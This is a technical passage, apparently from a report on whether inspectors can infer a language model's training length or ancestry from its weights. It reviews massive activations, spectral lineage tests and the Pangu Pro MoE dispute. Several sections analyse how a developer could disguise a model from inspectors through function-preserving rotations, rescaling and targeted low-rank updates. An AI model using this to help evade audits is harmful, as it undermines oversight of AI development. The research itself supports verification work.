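Even when the curve fits a known training run well, an inspector can't use it to infer the run's length from the finished model. A finished model gives one ratio per layer, but the curve for that layer has five unknown constants. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues can partly predict the constants from the model's architecture, but they predict the timing of the growth with only moderate accuracy. Logarithmic growth is also slow. With κ at zero and t₀ negligible, doubling the training length adds 0.69A to the ratio, whether the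 run grows from one trillion tokens to two or from ten trillion to twenty.

Model size affects the ratio far more than this. The ratio ended at 83 in the smallest Pythia model and at 3,200 in the largest, although both trained for the same number of steps.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) looked for the causes of these curves by training models with 51 to 380 million weights and analysing Pythia checkpoints. Which channels become massive depends on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their top three channels. Within one run, though, the eventual top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

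Weight decay then limits how large the activations become. When McClendon and colleagues continued a run from near its peak without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% on the usual falling schedule. The massive activation itself levelled off at the constant rate instead of declining.

They also repeated the run with four decay settings λ from 0.05 to 0.4. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so the eightfold range of λ changed the peak by a factor of about 2.8. A simple balance gives the same exponent. Suppose the optimiser pushes the activation m up at a rate c/m, while decay pulls it down at a rate λm. Growth stops when

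c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ).

McClendon and colleagues chose the form c/m to match the measured exponent, so the agreement on λ isn't independent evidence. But the same form implies that growth before the peak follows the square root of time, and they measured that directly in the weights that produce the activation.

During the later decline at λ = 0.1, the norm of those weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2. Measuring only the size of the weights would therefore have missed the decline. Its cause is unknown.

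### What the size says about training length

The size of massive activations depends on the optimiser and the architecture, as well as on model size and weight decay. McClendon and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser other than Adam to train a model with 1.4 billion weights on one trillion tokens, and the model did not develop the usual outliers. Su and colleagues found that adding output gates (trained factors that can turn down a layer's output) to the ordinary attention layers of hybrid models greatly reduced the massive activations.

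A model without massive activations was therefore not necessarily trained briefly, and finding them shows only that training got past an early stage. In one of Su and colleagues' models, which has 340 million weights, they were visible after one billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards.

A more promising measure is how sharply the top few channels stand out from the rest. McClendon and colleagues took the token that attracts the most attention, sorted its channels by size, and found the largest ratio between neighbours. In Pythia-410m, this ratio rose from near 1 early in training to about 17 at the end, and it was still growing long after the ratio of the largest value to the median had mostly settled. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels' share of the token's squared norm rose from 55% to 99%. That share has almost no room left to grow, so it couldn't distinguish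 long training runs from longer ones. The ratio between neighbours has no upper limit, but nobody has tested whether it keeps growing over trillions of tokens, or how it depends on weight decay and the optimiser.

### What a tiny update can change

Setting one weight to zero is an update of rank 1 that changes a single entry. In the untrained random matrix from the earlier examples, removing a weight of 0.8 is an update with a relative size of about 1%. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value can move by more than 0.8, and by interlacing, at most one can cross any threshold. But if the matching entry of z is 1,600, that weight produces an activation of 1,280, and the update removes it. Apart from statistics of individual weights, such as the largest weight or the kurtosis, no other global statistic covered here responds so strongly to so small a change. (Function-preserving rotations can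 also spread an outlier over many channels.)

The obstacle is the loss of function, which also occurs with changes much smaller than removal. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* fine-tuned only the most important weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and accuracy on school science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. The trained weights had changed by only 8% on average. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%. The random comparison comes from a single run, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it chose the important weights by size or by their effect on activations. Still, the large contrast suggests that even small changes to some of these weights can harm the model when the rest of it is left unchanged.

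These experiments remove or alter outliers that a model already relies on. Because removal damages the model, an inspector has some protection against a developer who disguises a model that way. The experiments don't show whether a developer could instead add convincing outliers to a model that has none.

After McClendon and colleagues removed the massive activation from their 51-million-weight model, further training restored it. When they instead doubled the activation, 73% of the resulting excess in the token's overall size disappeared within 300 steps. Neither result shows how much training a model with billions of weights would need to recover, or whether it would regain its full performance. McClendon and colleagues expect a suppressed outlier to reappear in other channels and cite their comparison of random seeds as confirmation. But that comparison shows only that separate training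 runs produce outliers in different channels, not that an outlier moves when its original channel is blocked.

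## Lineage tests under fine-tuning, noise and reparameterisation

A lineage test compares the weights of two models to decide whether they share an ancestor, usually to settle a question about licensing or copying. The test works only if its statistic survives whatever the second developer did to the weights. Published lineage tests therefore provide indirect evidence of which statistics survive real fine-tuning, and they cover many more models than direct before-and-after studies do.

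Most of these tests compare how a statistic varies from layer to layer and ignore its overall level. Someone with only one finished model to inspect would often need that level, so a high similarity score can overstate how well the useful part of the statistic survives.

### Tail exponents layer by layer

In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues use the Hill estimator to calculate the exponent α for every weight matrix. A Llama-style layer has seven matrices, so a model with 32 layers has 224 exponents. For each matrix type, they rank the layers of each model by α and correlate the two rankings. Their measure of the models' similarity is the average of the seven correlations.

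This score depends only on the order of the exponents. If α is 2.1, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 in four successive layers of one model and 3.1, 3.4, 3.2 and 3.9 in the corresponding layers of the other, the similarity is 1, the maximum.

The team took 128 public models with documented ancestry, all derived from eight base models, and matched each to the most similar base. The match was correct for 126 of the 128 models (98.44%), and most of the confusion was between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B. Two other similarity measures, which use the exponents themselves instead of their ranks, were also nearly always correct. This suggests that the exponents' values, as well as their ranks, survive ordinary fine-tuning.

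| Pair of models | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and six fine-tuned versions | 0.97 or higher |
| Three reinforcement-learning models and their starting models | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B before and after adding noise as large as the weights | 0.97–0.98 |
| Llama-2-7B before and after setting 30% or 50% of weights to zero | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B before and after setting 70% of weights to zero | 0.40 |
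| A merged model and each of its three parents | 0.80–0.87 |
| Llama-2-7B and the first Llama-7B, trained separately | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B and five other separately trained models | 0.60–0.77 |

The test is weakest on the two generations of Llama, which score 0.92. This is higher than the scores of the pruned and merged models, which are true descendants, so no single threshold classifies every pair correctly. The weights of the two Llama models are otherwise almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.01 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Matching a model to the closest of eight bases is easier, because the right answer is always among the candidates.

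The layers rank in nearly the same order in both models, probably because Meta gave them a similar architecture and training recipe. Meta trained the first on about 1 trillion tokens and the second on about 2 trillion, so the ranking may be little help to an inspector who wants to estimate compute.

The noise experiment shows that the ranking can fail to reveal large changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues added independent random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation γ times that of the matrix. At γ = 1, the relative size of the update is about 100%, far larger than any light fine-tuning would produce.

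| Noise strength γ | Similarity of α rankings | Cosine similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The last column is close to 1/√(1 + γ²), as expected for independent noise. The rankings barely changed, but the noise generally raised α, so a similarity of 0.98 does not mean that α stayed the same.

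*Spectral Signatures* also tracks the exponents through a pretraining run. α started high and uniform across layers, then fell, and its pattern over depth had mostly settled after about 16,000 steps. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* found similar early settling in normalised spectra, and both measures have the same drawback for estimating training length.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

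A developer can also alter the weights without any training and without changing the model's outputs. Suppose a model multiplies an input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. For any invertible matrix C,

(BC⁻¹)(CA) = BA,

so the pair CA and BC⁻¹ computes exactly the same function as A and B. This is a function-preserving reparameterisation. In the table below, A is the 2 × 2 matrix from the introduction to singular values, and BA always has the rows (3, 0) and (8, 10).

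| Change | Rows of A | Rows of B | Singular values of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0), (4, 5) | (1, 0), (0, 2) | 6.71, 2.24 |
| Swap the two hidden units | (4, 5), (3, 0) | (0, 1), (2, 0) | 6.71, 2.24 |
| Multiply A by 10 and B by 1/10 | (30, 0), (40, 50) | (0.1, 0), (0, 0.2) | 67.1, 22.4 |
| Rotate between A and B | (5, 4), (0, 3) | (0.6, −0.8), (1.6, 1.2) | 6.71, 2.24 |
| Scale the two units by 10 and 1/10 | (30, 0), (0.4, 0.5) | (0.1, 0), (0, 20) | 30.0, 0.50 |

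Reordering hidden units moves weights to new positions without changing their values or any spectrum or norm, but it makes a direct comparison of weights fail. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the hidden units in the MLPs of Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity with the original MLP matrices fell to zero, while the similarity of the α rankings stayed at 1.

A developer can scale A by c and B by 1/c to change their norms by any factor without changing the stable rank or α. A norm is therefore weak evidence about training if the developer might be trying to disguise the model.

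A rotation keeps the norms and the whole spectrum but changes the individual weights, so the largest weight and the kurtosis change too. It also changes the activations between the two matrices. In the example, the input (1, 0) produces the intermediate values (3, 4) before the rotation and (5, 0) after it. This rotation concentrates the signal in one coordinate, but others can spread a signal over many.

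Scaling hidden units by different factors is the only change in the table that alters the shape of the spectrum, raising the ratio of the two singular values from 3 to 60. The invariance proof in *Spectral Signatures* covers permutations, rotations and a common scale factor for each matrix, but not this case. So two models that compute the same function can have different values of α for the same weight matrix.

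In a real transformer, the operations between the two matrices limit which changes leave the model's output unchanged. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so reordering the units is harmless but rotating them is not. In a Llama-style MLP, the developer can still trade scale between W_up and W_down, because the nonlinear function acts only on the output of W_gate. An attention head has no nonlinear function between its value and output matrices, so any invertible C works there. Most current models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so C has to be compatible with that rotation.

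A developer can also permute or rotate the hidden state that passes between layers, provided they adjust every matrix that reads or writes it. A permutation moves a massive activation to another channel, while a rotation can hide it by spreading it across many. If a rotation spreads Llama-2-7B's largest activation of 2,622 evenly over 4,096 channels, each receives 2,622/√4,096, or about 41, which is below the threshold of 100. QuaRot, a published quantisation method, openly uses such rotations because a model without outliers is easier to store and run with 4-bit numbers. The absence of outlier channels is therefore not a sign that a developer has tried to hide anything.

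### Products that stay the same

Some lineage tests avoid the problem by comparing products of matrices. The product BA does not depend on C, so its singular values don't either. In attention, the corresponding products are W_qᵀW_k for queries and keys and W_oW_v for values and outputs. If the developer also permutes or rotates the hidden state, each product M becomes RMRᵀ for some orthogonal matrix R, and its singular values stay the same.

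A developer can shift scale between the normalisation layer's trained factors and the attention matrices that follow. The matrix products are therefore invariant only if an inspector first multiplies the factors into the matrices.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces GhostSpec, a test that uses both products. For each layer, GhostSpec rescales the largest singular values of each product to run from 0 to 1, then computes the mean squared difference between the two models' values. If the models differ in depth, a matching procedure pairs up their layers. On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec had an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no missed descendants and no false matches. This score is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the threshold that maximised it on those same pairs.

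Invariance to reparameterisation doesn't guarantee that a statistic separates model families, and GhostSpec did less well on some pairs in *Spectral Signatures*. It gave a similarity of 0.94 for Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, which were trained separately, and 0.89 for Qwen-1.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. It gave only 0.46 for Polaris-7B, a reinforcement-learning model, and its own starting model.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compares models using only the query–key product in the first eight layers. It takes the product's 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues of a smaller product of the same two matrices, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full one. It normalises each list, adds up the absolute differences between the two models, and counts them as related if this distance is below 24.

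The results for Llama-2-7B include descendants with very different amounts of further training:

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Further training tokens | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance-7B | 5 million | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.86 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.46 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 1.21 |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 12.66 |
| Llemma 7B | 700 billion | 12.71 |
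| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | trained separately | 34.5 |

The spectrum of the product hardly changes after up to 13 billion tokens of further training, which fits the small changes that Borodin and colleagues saw after 10 to 50 billion tokens. Continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens moves it much further, to more than a third of the distance to the nearest separately trained model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained on a trillion tokens of mathematics, is 13.2 from Qwen2.5-7B, and the code version of the same base is 21.0 away. But the distance is a poor measure of how many tokens a model was trained on. WizardMath is closer to the base than the finance model is, despite having over a hundred times as much training data, so the learning rate and the type of data probably matter too.

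*SELF* also allows a direct check of Weyl's inequality on real fine-tuning. For Llama-2-7B-Chat and Code Llama, it gives the spectral norm of the change in the query–key product in each of the first eight layers, and the total shift of the 256 largest singular values. On average, the singular values moved by 0.4% to 2.5% of the maximum the inequality allows, so the worst-case bounds are very loose for these updates. The update to the query matrices was 13 to 20 times as large in Code Llama as in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

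In the first eight layers of Llama-2-7B, eigenvalues separated related from unrelated models better than singular values did, even though eigenvalues should be more fragile. A small update can move the eigenvalues of a non-symmetric matrix a long way. For such an update, the shift is at most the update's spectral norm times the eigenvalue's condition number, which averaged 21 to 35 in those layers and reached 931 for one eigenvalue.

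The results depended heavily on which layers the team used. With the first eight, the smallest distance between unrelated models exceeded the largest distance between related ones by 11.3. The two groups overlapped slightly with the middle eight layers and badly with the last eight. Value and output matrices also failed to separate the groups. Heavily pruned models, which count as related, may explain part of the overlap, since they had the largest related distance even in the first eight layers. Still, good results from early query and key matrices may not hold for the rest of the network.

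SELF tests for inherited weight structure, so by design it misses copying through a model's outputs. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B's weights and learned from the outputs of two other models. Its distance from Llama-2-7B is 0.44, while its distances from the other two are 45 and 56, well inside the range for unrelated models.

Both teams also tried fine-tuning that deliberately pushed the spectrum away from the original. Wang and colleagues report that they could not change it much in a 1-billion-weight model without hurting performance. In SELF's trials on Llama-2-7B, the distance stayed below 17 even after language quality badly degraded. These trials lasted at most about 15 steps, though, so they are weak evidence about what a longer, gentler run could achieve.

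### Norms, standard deviations and the Pangu dispute

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compute a "Trace" score for two models by taking the Frobenius norm of each matrix and correlating the two models' sequences of norms across layers. All 20 pairs of a base model and a fine-tuned version scored at least 0.997. The highest score was 0.930 for two models of different sizes from the same series, and 0.622 for independently trained models.

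Scaling every layer's norm by the same factor doesn't change a correlation, so this result is consistent with every matrix shrinking by 10% in some instruction-tuned models. It shows that fine-tuning preserves the pattern of norms across layers, though it may change the norms themselves. Scaling layers by different factors would change the score without changing the model's function.

Chen and colleagues also tested the score after adding slight random noise to the weights. It did not change for most pairs, but it fell from 0.617 to 0.029 for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, and from 0.868 to 0.426 for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. These drops are hard to believe, and a numerical error is a more likely cause than the noise. The paper gives the standard deviation of the noise as 0.0001 in one place and implies 0.01 in others. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, noise of 0.0001 would raise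 a norm by about 0.001%, and noise of 0.01 would raise it by 12%. A rival test based on the standard deviation of the weights gave the same scores before and after the noise, to four decimal places. When the average weight is near zero, that standard deviation is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, so a real effect of the noise should have appeared in both tests.

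Yoon and colleagues used that rival test in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025). They compared the standard deviations of weights layer by layer and concluded that Pangu Pro MoE, a Huawei mixture-of-experts model, was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei publicly denied it.

Later measurements show that a high correlation on this test does not prove descent. Chen and colleagues examined 27 pairs of independently trained models, and five pairs scored above 0.92, including Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 0.956. Ordinary fine-tuned models scored at least 0.997, so the test works well for them. Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts changes it much more, so a true descendant of that kind could score lower.

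Two other tests also place Pangu Pro MoE closest to the Qwen2.5-14B family. In *Spectral Signatures*, its α rankings have a similarity of 0.91 to Qwen2.5-14B, 0.87 and 0.84 to two models derived from it, and only 0.30 to Qwen1.5-14B. GhostSpec scores one of these derived models highest, followed by Qwen2.5-14B. *Spectral Signatures* describes Pangu Pro MoE as derived from Qwen2.5, while Wang and colleagues describe the connection as potential and ask for further evidence.

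The evidence better supports the more cautious reading. The tests agree and Qwen1.5 scores low, which makes a coincidence less likely. But 0.91 is slightly below the score for the two separately trained Llama models, and the three tests are not fully independent because they all summarise how the size or spectrum of the weights varies with depth. Comparing the directions of the weights would be more decisive.

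Chen and colleagues ran a test that matches layers and then compares their attention weights. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.67, while no other pair of models from the same series scored above 0.09. The two models' shared outlier channel had already suggested that Mixtral's training started from Mistral-7B's weights, and this result supports that.

### Directions that record the amount of fine-tuning

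Chen and colleagues' second score compares singular vectors. For each matrix, it finds the principal angles between the spaces spanned by each model's top 256 output directions. It then averages the cosines of the three largest angles, in the three layers where the models differ most. The score is 1 for identical spaces.

Unlike the other statistics, this one fell steadily as fine-tuning increased. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,200 to 52,000 instruction examples with otherwise identical settings, the score dropped from 0.976 to 0.889. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.814. Trace stayed at 0.997 or above throughout.

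However, an inspector could not use this score to measure how much training a model has had, because it requires the original weights and measures only training since the two models diverged. It is also very sensitive to changes that involve no training. Storing Qwen2.5-7B in 4-bit numbers lowered the score to 0.357, less than half the score of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Wedin's theorem suggests that this happens because a small disturbance can swap directions across the cutoff when the 256th and 257th singular values are close together, as they usually are, and the score picks out the worst-aligned directions.

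### Family identity and training compute

A statistic can identify a model's family perfectly without containing any information about compute. To identify lineage, it only has to differ between separately trained models and persist in their descendants. Random initialisation could produce such a difference. To measure compute, a statistic would have to change with the length of pretraining in a way that can be distinguished from the effects of other choices, such as the data and the learning rate.

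Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, separate two kinds of information within a single matrix. An MLP layer reads the hidden state through one matrix and writes to it through another. Leaving out the nonlinear function, the product M of the two maps the hidden state back to its own d channels. It splits into

M = (tr M / d) · I + E,

where tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and the diagonal of E sums to zero.

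The first part reflects training in general. In trained models from six language-model families, M has an unusually large trace when its two matrices come from the same layer. Thakur and Khoury correctly paired all the MLP matrices using only the trace, while in untrained networks at most 4% of the pairs were right. But the trace had an AUROC of 0.417 as a lineage test, slightly worse than guessing (0.5), because independently trained models share the pattern.

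Unlike the trace, which shows that training took place, the remainder E identifies a model's ancestor. It separated descendants from independent models without error (an AUROC of 1.0) in two sets of small networks, including language models with 30 million weights. Models trained separately have nearly unrelated remainders, even when one has learned to imitate the other's outputs.

Successfully tracing lineage doesn't show how either part depends on the number of training tokens. The descendants in a lineage study share one pretraining run, so comparing them can show whether a statistic survives fine-tuning, but not whether it reflects the length of that run. Testing this would require models trained from scratch for different lengths, with recipes that vary independently of length, as in the *Hyper-Representations* experiments on tiny networks.

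## What it would take to move the whole spectrum

A disguiser is a party that wants a finished model's weights to suggest a different training history. To give a matrix a particular new spectrum, the disguiser needs an update of at least a certain rank and size, and the model must still work afterwards. The theorems that limit what an update can change also give the minimum rank and size, but only experiments can show how hard it is to keep the model working.

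### Minimum rank and minimum size

The cumulative spectrum gives the share of singular values below each threshold. By interlacing, an update of rank r changes that share by at most r/n, where n is the number of singular values. If the cumulative spectra of two 4096-wide matrices differ by 5 percentage points at any threshold, an update that turns one matrix into the other must have a rank of at least 205, since 0.05 × 4096 = 204.8.

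By Mirsky's inequality, the Frobenius norm of the update is at least √( Σ (τᵢ − σᵢ)² ), where σᵢ and τᵢ are the old and new singular values, each sorted in descending order.

An update reaches this minimum if it keeps the singular vectors of W and changes only the singular values. If W = UΣVᵀ and T is the diagonal matrix of new singular values, the update is Δ = U(T − Σ)Vᵀ. U and V are orthogonal, so they leave the Frobenius norm unchanged, and ‖Δ‖_F equals the square root above.

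Here are the two minimums for some changes to the idealised power-law matrix:

| New spectrum | Minimum rank | Minimum relative size |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 smallest values rise to the level of the largest | 16 | 36% |
| Power law with α = 2.50 instead of 2.85, same smallest value | about 315 | 20% |
| Every value shrinks by 10% | 1,323 | 10% |
| Spectrum of a random matrix with the same Frobenius norm | about 1,750 | 36% |

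The first and last rows need updates of the same size, but their minimum ranks differ by a factor of about 100. Changing a summary statistic is also much easier than changing the whole spectrum. Raising 64 values to the level of the largest lowers the fitted α to 2.54, with a fifth of the rank that the full α = 2.50 spectrum requires. But that update would have to be 72% as large as W, and the rest of the spectrum would still look like the old one.

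Ordinary training needs a much larger update than the minimum, because most of a typical update rotates the singular vectors. For example, an update with independent random entries must be 46% as large as W to raise the singular values of the untrained random matrix by 10%, while the smallest update that could do so is 10% as large as W.

Mirsky's inequality doesn't account for the inputs a matrix receives or what later layers do with its outputs, so an update that reaches the minimum may still break the model. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the model picks whichever output is larger. The input (0.6, 1) gives (1.2, 1), so the model picks the first. If the larger singular value drops to 1.6, the same input gives (0.96, 1), and the model picks the second.

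He and Cao's replacement experiments were minimum-size updates of this kind. Some left the scores almost unchanged, while another reduced accuracy to zero. (A function-preserving reparameterisation avoids this problem for some matrices, but it cannot change the spectra of the products that some lineage tests compare.)

### How much the model depends on the bulk

Most of the evidence on the bulk comes from removing singular values. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410m into tenths. They set one tenth to zero in all matrices of one type and measured how much perplexity rose.

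Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage decreased as the removed singular values got smaller, and the attention output matrices depended on only a few singular values. But in the two MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle, even though it changes the weights less.

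The shape of the matrix may be part of the reason. In a square random matrix, the smallest singular values are close to zero, so removing the smallest tenth of them is an update with a relative size of only about 3%. MLP matrices are not square, and even their smallest singular values start well above zero. Staats and colleagues suggest that training can store information in these small values by shrinking some directions relative to others. They also found that the input directions of these values overlap with the main patterns in the layer's activations, and that much of this overlap appears late in pretraining.

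Fine-tuned models seem to depend on small singular values too. *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022) found that removing the smallest tenth of a BERT model's singular values reduced performance as much as removing the second-largest tenth. Staats and colleagues tested BERT on a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy stayed within the variation between five random seeds when they removed the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, but dropped sharply when they removed it afterwards.

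They conclude that small singular values become important only through fine-tuning. However, in the first case the model was trained further after the removal, and that training could have repaired the damage. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The second matters more for a disguiser, since it would mean that further training can restore some of the function that a change to the spectrum destroys.

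How much damage a removal does also depends on the test, because a model can keep its benchmark score while much of its behaviour changes. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that removing the smallest 5% to 15% of singular values leaves task accuracy largely unchanged. The paper itself examined the output layer, which turns hidden states into scores for each possible next token. Removing the hidden state's component along the bottom 5% of directions left the model's original top-ranked token in first place in only 15% to 16% of documents.

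Someone disguising a model could shift its singular values by a few per cent, which might do far less harm than setting them to zero. Few experiments have tested such shifts. Borodin and colleagues restored the original spectra after continued pretraining without harming the model, but those spectra were nearly the same as the ones they replaced.

### Many merged low-rank updates

When a developer merges several adapters into W one after another, the rank of the total update is at most the sum of their ranks, so reaching rank 205 takes at least 13 adapters of rank 16. It takes more if later adapters reuse the directions of earlier ones.

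In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) pretrained language models by repeatedly merging adapters into the weights. They trained a model with 350 million weights normally for 5,000 steps, then used three successive adapters of rank 128 for another 15,000. The adapters' combined update to each matrix could therefore have a rank of up to 384, out of a possible 1,024 or more. With a single adapter, most of the update's singular values were zero and a few exceeded 1.5. With three, many more lay between 0.1 and 1, as in full training. So ranks do accumulate in practice, although these are the spectra of the update and not of the merged matrices.

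Merging alone doesn't guarantee this. When a model with 130 million weights was trained from scratch, restarting the adapter gave a perplexity of 34.25, no better than the 34.17 of a single adapter. Lialin and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which push the new adapter back towards the old one's directions. Changing the optimiser and learning-rate schedule to prevent this lowered perplexity to 29.77. Adding an initial stage of full-rank training lowered it to 25.04, compared with 23.65 for full-rank training throughout. But a single adapter reached 25.46 after the same initial stage, so the restarts contributed much less than the full-rank stage.

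Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025) examined the merged weights in *Investigating ReLoRA*. They trained models with 11 and 66 million weights on 42 billion tokens for 20,000 steps. They used rank-16 adapters from the start and restarted them every 2,000 steps, so the total rank of the updates could reach 160. In the larger model, the effective rank of the matrices fell steadily under ReLoRA but stayed flat under ordinary training. The ReLoRA model also had higher condition numbers and performed worse than the ordinarily trained one.

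A likely explanation is that the adapters strengthened a limited number of directions and left much of the random bulk in place. If so, the top of the spectrum moved well before the bulk did, as we would expect from interlacing. Weiss and colleagues ran each setting only once and left out the full-rank stage that had helped so much in the earlier work.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, also states that a sum of low-rank updates can have high rank. But reaching high rank can take many rounds. *Sparse Spectral Training and Inference on Euclidean and Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (2024) notes that each round learns only a small subset of the singular values, and gives this as one reason such training falls short of full-rank training.

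Low-rank training also saves much less compute than memory, because every training example still passes through all the frozen weights. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, ReLoRA cut training time by about 9% on a server with eight A100 chips, and by more on slower hardware. Training a long series of adapters would therefore take nearly as much compute as full training on the same number of tokens.

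### Learning rate and weight decay over a whole run

Choices applied throughout pretraining can change the shape of the spectrum without harming the model. *AlphaDecay* (He et al.) gave each type of matrix its own weight decay and adjusted it during training. Compared with uniform decay, this raised α in the attention matrices and lowered it in the MLP matrices. Perplexity improved slightly in models with 60 million to 1 billion weights.

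*One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with the learning rate, setting it higher for layers with a high α. In a model with 135 million weights, α ended lower in every group of matrices than under a uniform rate, and perplexity was 17.03 instead of 17.86. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so an inspector who inferred longer training from the lower α would have been wrong.

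Some evidence suggests that the bulk can move as well. *PC Layer* (2026) applies a polynomial transformation to certain weight matrices throughout pretraining. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion weights, the transformed matrices had fewer singular values near the bottom of their range and more in the middle than those of an ordinary model. But the paper divides each spectrum by its largest value before comparing them, so a drop in the largest value would produce some of this shift on its own. In the idealised matrix, removing the 16 largest values raises the median from 13% to 27% of the maximum, although its absolute value hardly changes.

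All three methods act from the beginning of training, when the spectrum changes most easily. He, Tu and colleagues found that α changed substantially over about the first 20% of training and then largely settled. Someone trying to disguise a finished model starts after this period.

The bound in *The Stability of Singular Distribution* helps explain the timing, because it allows less change per step when the learning rate is low or the matrix has a large norm. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues broadly fit this bound. In GPT-2 Small, a tenfold cut in the learning rate immediately slowed the change in the spectrum. In a LLaMA-style model with 500 million weights, the spectrum changed faster with weight decay than without it, which they attribute to smaller norms. The rate of change also depended on the optimiser, and was about ten times lower per step with Muon than with Adam.

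The learning rate is usually low by the end of pretraining. Raising it again should let the spectrum move faster, but too high a rate makes the model worse. In *One LR Doesn't Fit All*, pretraining a model with 1 billion weights at five times the best uniform rate gave a perplexity of 30.56 instead of 9.77. That run started from random weights, so it doesn't show how high the rate can go for a model that is already pretrained.

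Small changes per step can add up to a large change over a long run. After the spectrum of GPT-2 Small had settled, its normalised values still changed by about 10⁻⁴ per step. For a 768-wide matrix, the Euclidean norm of those values is at least 1/√768, or 0.036, so each step could change the spectrum by up to 0.3%. If all these changes went in the same direction, they would transform the spectrum within a few hundred steps. Since the spectrum stays stable for thousands of steps, most of the changes must cancel out.

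### Continued training of all the weights

Full-parameter training has no rank limit, yet it usually leaves the spectrum almost unchanged. *GRRR* (2026) compared models before and after 29 stages of supervised or reinforcement learning, and reported that the singular values barely changed even where the updates were large. This supports the view that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

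However, the measures in *GRRR* are not very sensitive to changes in the bulk. One is the cosine similarity between the two sorted lists of singular values. Shrinking every value by 10% leaves it at exactly 1, and changing the idealised matrix from α = 2.85 to α = 2.50 lowers it only to 0.992. The other is the largest shift of any singular value, divided by the spectral norm. In the idealised matrix, moving the median by 8% would count as only 1%.

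An update can have more directions than the task needs. In the 7-billion-weight models of Borodin and colleagues, removing the smallest half of an update's singular values did not measurably reduce accuracy on GSM8K. In the 13-billion-weight models, neither did removing the smallest 70%. The singular vectors that rotated most were near the narrow peaks in the attention heads' spectra.

Some of these runs doubled the model's training data from 20 billion tokens to 40 billion. If the spectra were as stable in those runs as Borodin and colleagues report for continued pretraining in general, the number of extra tokens matters less than how the developer trains on them. Their continued runs used a low, falling learning rate, whereas their separate, longer pretraining runs ended with different spectra.

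Continued training leaves clearer traces when it is very long. In *Spectral Signatures*, Zhang and colleagues found that Code Llama and similar models form their own cluster when Llama 2's descendants are grouped by tail exponent. Code Llama's further training was a quarter as long as Llama 2's pretraining.

Long training can also change a spectrum while the model gets worse. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) followed the output layer of small Pythia models through pretraining. The layer's singular values became increasingly equal, until one abruptly became dominant. Performance dropped at about the same time. This happened in only one layer and may not apply to the rest of the network, but it shows that a large spectral change can occur late in training without the model improving.

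The number of operations needed for further training is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. By the same formula, pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Training it on another 20 billion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²⁰, or 1% as many.

Whether 1% is enough to move the whole spectrum while keeping the model useful is an empirical question. Biderman and colleagues' longest runs on Llama-2-7B had these proportions. The rank of their updates grew with the number of tokens, but the one full spectrum they plotted hardly changed. They were trying to teach the model code and mathematics, though, not to change its spectrum, so their result doesn't show what a deliberate attempt could achieve with the same amount of training.
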